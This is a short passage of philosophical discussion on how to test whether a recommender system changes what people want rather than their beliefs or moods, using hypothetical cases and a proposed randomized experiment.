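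To test whether a system changes what people want, rather than their beliefs or passing moods, an experimenter could randomly assign people to use it or not. The experimenter could later give both groups the relevant facts and ask them to choose between outcomes. If the groups still chose differently, different beliefs about those facts would be a less likely explanation, and the delay would help rule out a passing mood. Even if the experiment showed that the system had changed what people wanted, it would not show whether the change was bad for them.

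The distinction also affects how much we can learn about Faith's case from Bob's. Carroll and colleagues deliberately let θ include beliefs and moods, because current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate them from preferences. Becoming a conspiracy theorist is largely a change of belief, and many preference theorists would discount wants that rest on false beliefs. Diana's tiredness is a temporary bodily state. A closer parallel to Faith's pill would be a recommender that turned a contented cyclist into an equally contented gardener without misleading her about either hobby.
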